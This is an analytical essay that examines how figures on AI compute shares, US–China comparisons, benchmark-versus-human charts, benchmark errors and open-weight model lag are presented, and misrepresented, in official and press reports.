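In the study's abstract, the 75 per cent is a share of "total performance in our dataset". The researchers left out that qualification in a heading of their executive summary, where they wrote that the United States "hosts 75% of AI supercomputers". On its website, Epoch AI gives the American share for May 2025 as about three-quarters of "global GPU cluster performance". (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.) Officials therefore already had an unqualified version of the figure when they came to write about it.

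*The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies* (Haag, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff note of 6 October, put the American share of "global high-end AI compute" at 74 per cent, China's at 14 per cent and the EU's at 4.8 per cent. These are shares of a sample that covers an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the global total, according to the text under the accompanying chart. The sentence that gives the figures presents them as shares of the world, so anyone who quotes it alone will leave out this limit.

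Haag's note also describes the United States as "controlling" this capacity, a change from Pilz and colleagues, who counted machines by location. They point out that a foreign company may own a system in the United States and that customers anywhere can rent one through a cloud service. Control is a stronger claim than location, and the difference matters greatly for export policy because a Chinese company can rent chips abroad that it could not import.

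The note gives a much stronger warning in an appendix, away from the 14 per cent figure. Haag writes there that indicators of China's position, including its high-end computing capacity, are unreliable, and that smuggling may lead to underestimates. The appendix also cites Chinese press reports that up to 80 per cent of the country's newly built computing resources were idle in early 2025, so capacity can also greatly overstate the amount of computing in use.

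The data behind the chart also conflict with the text. The Federal Reserve's *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies, Accessible Data* (2025) lists each country's capacity by month. For July 2025, it gives 1.12 × 10^21 operations per second for the United States and 3.59 × 10^20 for China, out of a total of 1.75 × 10^21, or shares of 64 per cent and 21 per cent. The American lead in the data is therefore about three to one, rather than the five to one given in the text.

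Different rules for which systems to include could have caused the mismatch, which the note does not explain. Pilz and colleagues left out possible duplicates, doubtful systems and machines that newer ones had replaced. For March 2025, the Federal Reserve's data include 23 per cent more American capacity and 89 per cent more Chinese capacity than their study. The chart and the text would differ in this way if Federal Reserve staff drew the chart from less strictly filtered data and took the percentages in the text from Epoch's own analysis.

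With the figures in the note and the study, an official could describe the American lead over China in at least seven ways.

| Measure | American amount for each Chinese unit | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Installed servers of all kinds | 1.6 | Haag |
| AI supercomputers, July 2025 | 3.1 | Federal Reserve data |
| Private investment in AI, 2013 to 2024 | 3.9 | Haag, from the AI Index |
| AI supercomputers, 16-bit speed, March 2025 | 4.8 | Pilz and colleagues |
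| AI supercomputers, shares in the text | 5.3 | Haag |
| AI supercomputers, in H100 equivalents | 7.7 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Top500 list of supercomputers, 2023 | 9.1 | Haag |

The ratio for H100 equivalents is higher than the one for 16-bit speed because it includes the faster 8-bit arithmetic of newer chips. Pilz and colleagues call it "almost 9 times" in the text, but their totals of 850,000 and 110,000 give 7.7. The Top500 ratio is probably too high, since China has stopped submitting its systems to that list, as Haag warns.

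The investment figure comes from Stanford HAI's 2025 Index, which put private investment in AI from 2013 to 2024 at $471 billion for the United States and $119 billion for China. Haag explains that private investment is a poor measure of an economy where local governments finance many companies, and cites research that Chinese government funds invested about $184 billion in AI firms over a decade. Adding that sum to China's total would reduce the ratio of American to Chinese investment from 3.9 to 1.6, though the two Chinese figures cover different periods and may count some of the same money.

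Haag treats other Stanford data with similar care. The note opens with four international rankings. China places second on Stanford's AI Vibrancy Tool, 11th on a UN innovation index, 23rd on a British consultancy's index and 30th on one by the International Monetary Fund. Haag uses the spread to argue against relying on such composite scores. Haag scrutinizes the capacity share less in the main text, perhaps because it looks like a simple measurement rather than a score.

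The note relies on Epoch's data for its statement that the United States dominates AI supercomputers. Its broader conclusion, that American advantages in infrastructure and investment are durable, has other support, including data centre construction. The note compares countries and does not propose or announce a decision, so the data was not decisive for any policy.

Four months later, the numbers appeared in a bank's newsletter, MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), which gave shares of "Relative AI Computational Power" as 75 per cent for the United States, 15 per cent for China and less than 5 per cent for the EU. The Federal Reserve had taken its numbers from Epoch AI, but the newsletter's source line names both, so they look like two sources that agree. The source line doesn't mention coverage, and its label, "2025-26 estimates", makes figures from the first half of 2025 seem more recent than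 they are.

Epoch AI has since marked the database as deprecated and directs users to a newer one on individual data centres, so the shares will not get more accurate. Pilz and colleagues suggested that governments could require companies to report their largest systems and total capacity. President Biden's 2023 order had begun to require reports on the largest systems, but its threshold of 10^20 operations per second was too high to produce a national total. In 16-bit arithmetic, Colossus was about twice the threshold, while Meta's system, the leading one in June 2024, was only a quarter of it.

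### Export controls and the size of the gap

A small performance gap can support opposite policies. Supporters of tighter export controls can argue that a narrow lead needs more protection, while opponents can reply that China has almost caught up despite the controls. Others can cite the same gap to argue for lighter regulation, on the grounds that any delay could lose American companies their lead.

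Chan's statement shows how one tracker figure could support opposite arguments, though the testimonies and the charter contain no case of this. He credits export controls with slowing China by making large-scale computing harder to obtain. But he adds that Chinese developers still "trail closely behind" the leaders, and that the controls have pushed China to build its own chip industry. He would keep the controls but put most of the effort into electricity supply, open models and computing for researchers.

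Tighter controls and lighter regulation can also be compatible. According to the House Science Committee, the administration's plan calls for stricter enforcement of chip controls, new controls on parts for chipmaking equipment, and faster permits for data centres. In its charter, the committee presents these measures as parts of one strategy but gives no figure for the gap between the United States and China.

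To judge the controls, Congress would need to know how large the gap would have been without them, which neither tracker's figures can show. Chan lists more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing rented overseas and distillation as reasons for the small gap. Stricter enforcement might widen the gap if smuggling and overseas rentals explain most of China's progress, but it would achieve less if efficiency explains most of it. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. If each matched an H100, that would be 9 to 18 per cent of Chinese capacity, after scaling up the database's total for its low coverage.

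Figures for Chinese chip production can also mislead. Chan cites domestic chips' 41 per cent share of China's market in 2025, about half of it Huawei's, as evidence of China's progress towards self-sufficiency. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a September 2026 estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot obtain foreign memory chips. The 41 per cent is a share of sales in China, where American controls keep out Nvidia's best products, while the 4 per cent compares Huawei's output with all of Nvidia's. Witnesses could accurately quote the 41 per cent to argue that the controls have backfired, or the 4 per cent to argue that they are working.

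## Benchmark charts and comparisons with human performance

The best-known chart comparing AI with people shows the top AI score on each benchmark as a coloured line and human performance as a horizontal line. The coloured lines start low, climb steeply and often cross the human line within a few years. Whether the data support the obvious conclusion, that AI has overtaken people at one ability after another, depends on how researchers rescaled the scores and whose performance they used as the human line.

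### Putting different tests on one scale

Douwe Kiela and colleagues drew an early version in 2021 to show how quickly benchmarks were "saturating", meaning that the best systems were reaching the human score. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 blog post by Kiela and three co-authors, brought the chart up to date and called the old one "hopelessly outdated". A score of 80 per cent can be excellent on one test and poor on another, so they rescaled every result:

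Rescaled score = (model's score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. It always becomes −1, and the human score always becomes 0. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* republishes the results multiplied by 100, so its lines start at −100.

*Technical Performance* (2026), the second chapter of Stanford HAI's latest AI Index, includes a chart that sets the human baseline at 100 per cent and apparently shows each model's score as a percentage of that baseline.

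The two scales can give very different impressions of the same results. Suppose people score 90 per cent on both test A and test B. The first model to take test A scored 40 per cent, and the first to take test B scored 80 per cent.

| Test and model | Raw score | Kiela's scale | AI Index's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first model | 40% | −1 | 44% |
| A, later model | 85% | −0.1 | 94% |
| A, newest model | 95% | +0.1 | 106% |
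| B, first model | 80% | −1 | 89% |
| B, later model | 85% | −0.5 | 94% |
| B, newest model | 95% | +0.5 | 106% |

The newest model beats people by five points on both tests. On Kiela's scale, its lead looks five times as large on test B as on the other test, only because the first model tested on B was already close to the human score. The AI Index's scale avoids this problem but does not adjust for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that guesses at random scores 25 per cent, which would appear as 28 per cent of a human score of 90.

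The choice of tests affects what a benchmark chart shows. Researchers usually design a new benchmark to be hard for current models, so its line starts low. Once models reach the human score, researchers replace the benchmark with a harder one, and a new line begins. The resulting series of steep lines is good evidence that tests quickly become too easy. It is weaker evidence about how much of human ability AI has matched, because the chart leaves out abilities that nobody has built a test for.

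Our World in Data also replaced the names of 12 benchmarks with the abilities they are supposed to measure. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks for language models, became "Complex reasoning", and GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, became "Math problem-solving". The credit line describes the changes as "minor processing". The new labels help readers who have never heard of the tests, but they turn a result on one set of questions into a claim about a whole ability.

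On Wikimedia Commons, the description of the chart *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* is more careful than the chart's broad labels. According to the description, a system that crosses the zero line "scored more points than humans". Anyone who pastes only the image into a briefing will leave out that explanation. The data end in 2023, and Our World in Data last updated them in April 2024.

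### Which humans set the line

ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, has two reasonable human baselines. The people who took the test averaged 60 per cent, but each puzzle was solved by at least two of them, so the baseline could also be set at 100 per cent. On the AI Index's scale, a chart could accurately show a model that scores 92.5 per cent at either 154 per cent of the first baseline or 92.5 per cent of the second.

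The higher line resembles the score of a group that gets credit for a puzzle whenever two of its members solve it. Different people may have solved different puzzles, so the line does not describe any particular person. It is useful for checking whether any puzzles remain that people can solve and AI cannot. The average is more useful for comparing a model with an ordinary test-taker, although some test-takers may have been in a hurry or not trying very hard.

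Broad tests of knowledge such as MMLU cover subjects from chemistry to law, and nobody is an expert in all of them. An expert baseline for the whole test has to combine the results of many specialists, so a model can score below it and still score higher than any one person would.

A human baseline can also be surprisingly low. OSWorld tests whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) can use ordinary computer programs. Stanford HAI reports that the best agent completed 66.3 per cent of the tasks in 2025, while the people tested completed 72.35 per cent. In the chapter's summary, Stanford HAI warns that agents "still fail roughly one in three attempts", but people failed more than one in four. Office workers using software they know would probably do better. If they completed 95 per cent of the tasks, the agent's score would fall from 92 per cent of the human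 baseline to 70 per cent.

These choices matter less when the gap between model and human scores is large. On ClockBench, a test of reading analogue clocks, the best model in the 2026 Index scored 50.6 per cent. Stanford HAI gives the human score as 90.1 per cent in the text and 90.7 per cent in the chart description, but the model is far behind on either figure.

### What the British and international reports used

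The chapters on AI capabilities in the UK government's October 2023 paper for the Bletchley summit contain an Epoch overview of recent AI achievements and a chart of how scores on BIG-Bench and MMLU rise with training compute, but no chart comparing benchmark scores with human performance. The government made that comparison in the text, where it wrote that GPT-4 scored "around the median human level" on calculus questions. Most adults cannot do calculus, so the "median human" was probably the median student in a calculus exam.

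The paper warned that models might rely heavily on memorisation, since they did worse on reworded versions of questions that resembled their training data. It also warned that users often discover abilities that tests before release had missed. Benchmark scores could therefore overstate or understate what a model can do.

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) questions whether human performance is the right comparison for judging risk. It states that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks at which it can match human performance". A model that is worse than people at most things could still be dangerous if it were very good at finding software flaws, while one that outscores people on a dozen reading tests could create no new danger.

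The May 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* called capabilities "difficult to estimate reliably" and explained that researchers can observe only how a system behaves in particular situations. A capability is a summary of that behaviour, so it partly depends on which situations the researchers tried.

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* opens with a chart that its chair, Yoshua Bengio, added after the writers had finished. OpenAI had just announced test results for o3, a new reasoning model, and the chart compares them with earlier scores in mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. The caption includes no human baseline, but Bengio wrote in the accompanying note that on some tests o3 "outperforms many (but not all) human experts".

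That wording is better than a single line for human performance because it allows for differences between experts. Bengio also pointed out that there was no public information about what o3 could do outside tests, especially on open-ended tasks. According to the caption, some of the newer models had also benefited from extra computing while they answered and from better supporting software, so part of the rise came from the conditions of the test.

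The 2026 edition has a similar chart, with Epoch as its source. It shows the scores of leading systems from April 2023 to November 2025 on SWE-bench Verified (programming), MATH and FrontierMath (mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions). Here too, the caption mentions no human baseline, and the comparison with people is in the text. Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems perform "at or above the level of human experts on standardised evaluations" in a growing range of subjects, but the sentence does not identify the experts or give their scores.

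For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs its own tests and compares models with its own expert baselines, so its main results do not depend on Stanford or Epoch. It reports that models have "far surpassed PhD-level experts" on some specialised knowledge in chemistry and biology. In the executive summary, it states only that "expert baselines are being surpassed rapidly".

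The institute sorts its cybersecurity tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. Models completed 9 per cent of the apprentice-level tasks in late 2023 and 50 per cent two years later. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for experts with more than ten years of experience. Completing some of these expert tasks is much easier than completing most of them, so this does not make the model equal to such an expert. The 50 per cent figure is more informative because readers can also see from it how often the models fail.

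### From one test to "better than humans"

The AI Index's own summaries sometimes go beyond its chart. The chart's description states that AI exceeds the human baseline "on several benchmarks", but that agents that use computers remain below it. The heading above the chart describes AI as "surpassing human-level performance", without mentioning particular tests or the exception. The overview in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) is more precise, stating that several models "meet or exceed human baselines" on graduate-level science questions, reasoning about text and images together, and competition mathematics.

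Retellings of these comparisons tend to keep the broad claim. Voronoi's *Comparing AI vs. Human Performance in Technical Tasks*, based on the 2025 Index, has the heading "AI Models are Surpassing Human Performance". The underlying chart covers eight benchmarks, including image classification, reading comprehension and competition mathematics. None of them tests whether a system can carry out a long project or work with people. The 2026 Index covers somewhat more of human work because it includes computer use.

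Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the problem that a high score may not carry over to real work. They attribute it partly to contamination, which happens when a model has trained on the questions used to test it. Such a model can repeat answers that it could not have worked out. They also cite research in which irrelevant details in a mathematics problem significantly reduced models' accuracy. A skill that depends so much on wording is narrower than the benchmark's name suggests, even though irrelevant details can distract people too.

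The choice of questions also affects the result. In a study that Bengio and colleagues describe, models correctly answered 79 per cent of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12 per cent of those about Ethiopia. A model could therefore score above a human baseline on a test made up mostly of questions about the United States and far below it on one about Ethiopia, and neither result would justify a general statement about its cultural knowledge.

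A model that answers better than a person may not help people work better. One experiment found that experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on complex tasks when they used AI, although they believed it was making them faster. Other studies that Bengio and colleagues cite found that programmers completed some tasks 20 to 30 per cent faster. The tools in all these studies are now fairly old, so the figures are a poor guide to current productivity. But the difference between the results shows that a benchmark score cannot replace a study of people at work.

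Bengio and colleagues keep this warning in their executive summary: test performance "does not reliably predict real-world utility or risk". But their introduction says that leading systems answer PhD-level science questions "as well as subject-matter experts", without mentioning that the evidence comes from standardised tests. The UK's 2023 papers and both earlier international editions also warn against treating scores as a direct measure of ability. The official reports are therefore generally more cautious than the headings on the charts, but someone who quotes a single sentence can easily leave out the caution.

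### Half an hour of programming

Some researchers compare AI with people by time instead of by score. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, measures how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of software tasks. It then estimates the length of task that an agent can complete at a chosen success rate. This scale has no natural upper limit, so it avoids the problem of a fixed human line, but the estimate depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

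Bengio and colleagues used METR's results in the list of key developments at the front of the 2026 edition. They wrote that agents could "reliably complete some tasks" of about half an hour, measured by the time a human programmer would need. A year earlier, the limit had been less than ten minutes. Elsewhere in the same edition, they give three more exact figures:

- Agents succeed about 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take experts 30 minutes.
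- To reach 80 per cent success, the most capable systems must keep to tasks of 25 minutes.
- The most capable systems succeed 50 per cent of the time on tasks of just over two hours.

The two figures for 80 per cent probably come from different models or dates, and both fit "about half an hour". The word "reliably" is more doubtful, because an agent with an 80 per cent chance of completing each task has only a 33 per cent chance of completing five in a row, if its failures are independent.

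According to AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), systems could complete some software tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". This is defensible at a 50 per cent success rate, but the release omits the rate. The list of key developments makes a very different claim, giving a shorter task length and including the success rate. The AI Security Institute wrote that the best systems it had tested could complete software tasks lasting more than an hour. All three statements describe roughly the same generation of models.

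The half-hour figure also went out of date quickly. The 2026 edition, which covers evidence published before December 2025, appeared in February 2026. By May, METR's best result at 80 per cent success was 3 hours 6 minutes, about six times as long. METR revised its set of tasks in January, which may account for some of the increase but surely not most of it.

Readers would not have expected this from the growth rate in the same edition. Bengio and colleagues reported that task length had been doubling every seven months, and projected tasks of several hours by 2027. At that rate, task length would have grown from 30 minutes in late 2025 to 54 minutes by May 2026, and would have reached 3 hours and 6 minutes in mid-2027, about a year later than it actually did.

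The statement was accurate for the evidence its writers had, but it was out of date by the summer of 2026. A government that used the half-hour figure then to decide how closely companies should supervise their agents would have badly underestimated what those agents could do. In the list of key developments, only the word "now" indicates when agents could complete such tasks, so putting the measurement date next to the figure would have helped.

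### Faulty questions in two benchmarks

The organisations behind the programming and mathematics scores in the 2026 edition's chart found serious faults in the tests after the scores had circulated.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems based on real requests to fix or improve software. A model's solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. On 23 February 2026, about three weeks after the international report appeared, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. In at least 82 of them (59.4 per cent), the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

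Flawed tests lower models' scores, while earlier exposure to the problems raises them. The 82 problems are 16 per cent of the benchmark, so a model that solved every problem properly could score as low as 84 per cent. A score well above that might mean the model remembered details of the original solutions that the tests happened to require. The audit covered only problems that models often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that accepted wrong solutions.

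Stanford HAI published the 2026 Index about seven weeks after the audit, yet its first takeaway is that performance on SWE-bench Verified rose "from 60% to near 100%" in a year, with no warning about the benchmark. The wording may also be misleading. AI Accelerator Institute's article on the Index, *The age of AI evangelism is over*, says that performance rose to nearly 100 per cent "of the human baseline". If that is correct, the chart shows performance relative to humans, but the takeaway makes the figure look like the share of problems solved. With a human baseline of 85 per cent, for example, "near 100 per cent" would mean that models solved just under 85 per cent of the problems.

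FrontierMath, Epoch's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, needed an even larger correction. In June 2026 Epoch published a second version that addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems and reduced Tier 4, the hardest group, from 50 problems to 43. Models usually lose marks for a correct answer when the reference answer is wrong, so the old scores probably understated what models could do.

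The size of the effect is uncertain because some errors may have been minor. In January 2026 Epoch AI described Tier 4 as "largely unsaturated", since all the models together had solved only 17 of its 48 private questions, or 35 per cent. On the extreme assumption that 42 per cent of those questions were impossible to answer correctly, the models had solved 61 per cent of the rest. Faulty questions can thus make a benchmark look harder than it is. By September, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected Tier 4, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

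Another 42 per cent figure, with a different meaning, appears in the 2026 Index, which warns of "error rates up to 42%" on widely used tests, with GSM8K the worst. But the chart's description calls the quantity "precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions that a screening method ranked as most suspicious. On that reading, reviewers confirmed faults in 21 of those 50 questions, and the whole test has more than a thousand. The share of faulty questions in GSM8K could therefore be far below 42 per cent. The Index's warning about unreliable tests is reasonable, but it seems to be based on a misreading of the chart.

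There is little public evidence of official corrections. The UK government's change log for its 2023 paper lists only one change, an annex added in April 2025, but that paper was published too early to use either benchmark's faulty scores. The Australian government's page for the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues lists an update on 1 June 2026 without explaining what changed. The page also gives the publication date as February 2025, a year too early. A 1 June update could have reflected OpenAI's audit but not Epoch's new version of FrontierMath, which came out eleven days later.

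When a benchmark is corrected, Epoch can replace the scores in its database, but a chart in a published report stays as it was. The damage in this case was limited because the 2026 edition used the chart to illustrate rapid progress, and the two benchmarks that weren't faulty also show large gains. Anyone who used an exact score from the chart to set a legal or testing requirement would have had a more serious problem.

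### How far open-weight models are behind

Another Epoch chart in the 2026 edition compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download. The distinction matters to regulators because users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model more easily, and the developer cannot recall it after release. Once a dangerous ability appears in a closed model, governments therefore have roughly as long to prepare as open-weight models take to catch up.

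The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from 39 benchmarks into a single score. A model needs results on at least four of them to get a score. Epoch introduced the index in October 2025 because the best models were scoring too close to the maximum on many individual tests. Combining tests also reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them.

The horizontal distance between the lines for closed and open-weight models is the lag. If a closed model first reaches a certain score in January and an open-weight model reaches it in September, the lag at that score is eight months. The vertical distance is the gap in points. If scores rise by about 15 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of recent progress, a one-year lag corresponds to a gap of about 15 points and a four-month lag to a gap of about 5 points.

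Bengio and colleagues give two figures for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The text says that leading closed models are "less than one year ahead" and refers the reader to a chart, but the chart's caption says that the best open-weight models lag "approximately one year behind". In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) had already put the lag at less than a year and said that it had shortened over time. The writers may have carried that phrase into the new edition and written the caption separately. "Less than one year" sets an upper limit, so the lag could be one month or eleven months.

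Older and newer estimates of the lag differ widely. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, cites a 2024 Epoch report that put the lag at about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. Epoch later estimated an average of four months. The caption's "less than one year" was still true, but it now described the lag poorly, because policymakers would have a third of the time it suggested.

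Individual open-weight models can lag by much less than the average. According to Bengio and colleagues, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 the month before. For other abilities the lag may be much longer, as the 22-month figure suggests. A regulator worried about biological weapons would need to know the lag for the relevant biology skills, which an average over 39 benchmarks cannot show.

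In the AI Index, by contrast, Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the best closed and open models "reopened in 2025", growing from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that the gap had narrowed over the previous year. The Index's figures are based on users' votes on Arena, which it also uses to compare American and Chinese models, while the Epoch chart is based on test results. The starting dates also differ, so both statements could be correct. Each could support a different policy on open-weight models.

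The 3.3 per cent figure depends on the rating scale's arbitrary starting point, as does the Index's percentage gap between the two countries. The ratings behind it, 1,503 and 1,454, imply that users would prefer the closed model in about 57 per cent of comparisons.

Epoch's index has a similar limitation, since its scores have no obvious meaning outside the scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds human baselines to the method behind the index to address this. The baselines would let readers see whether a model is closer to a beginner or an expert, but someone would have to decide which people represent each level, as with ARC-AGI-2.
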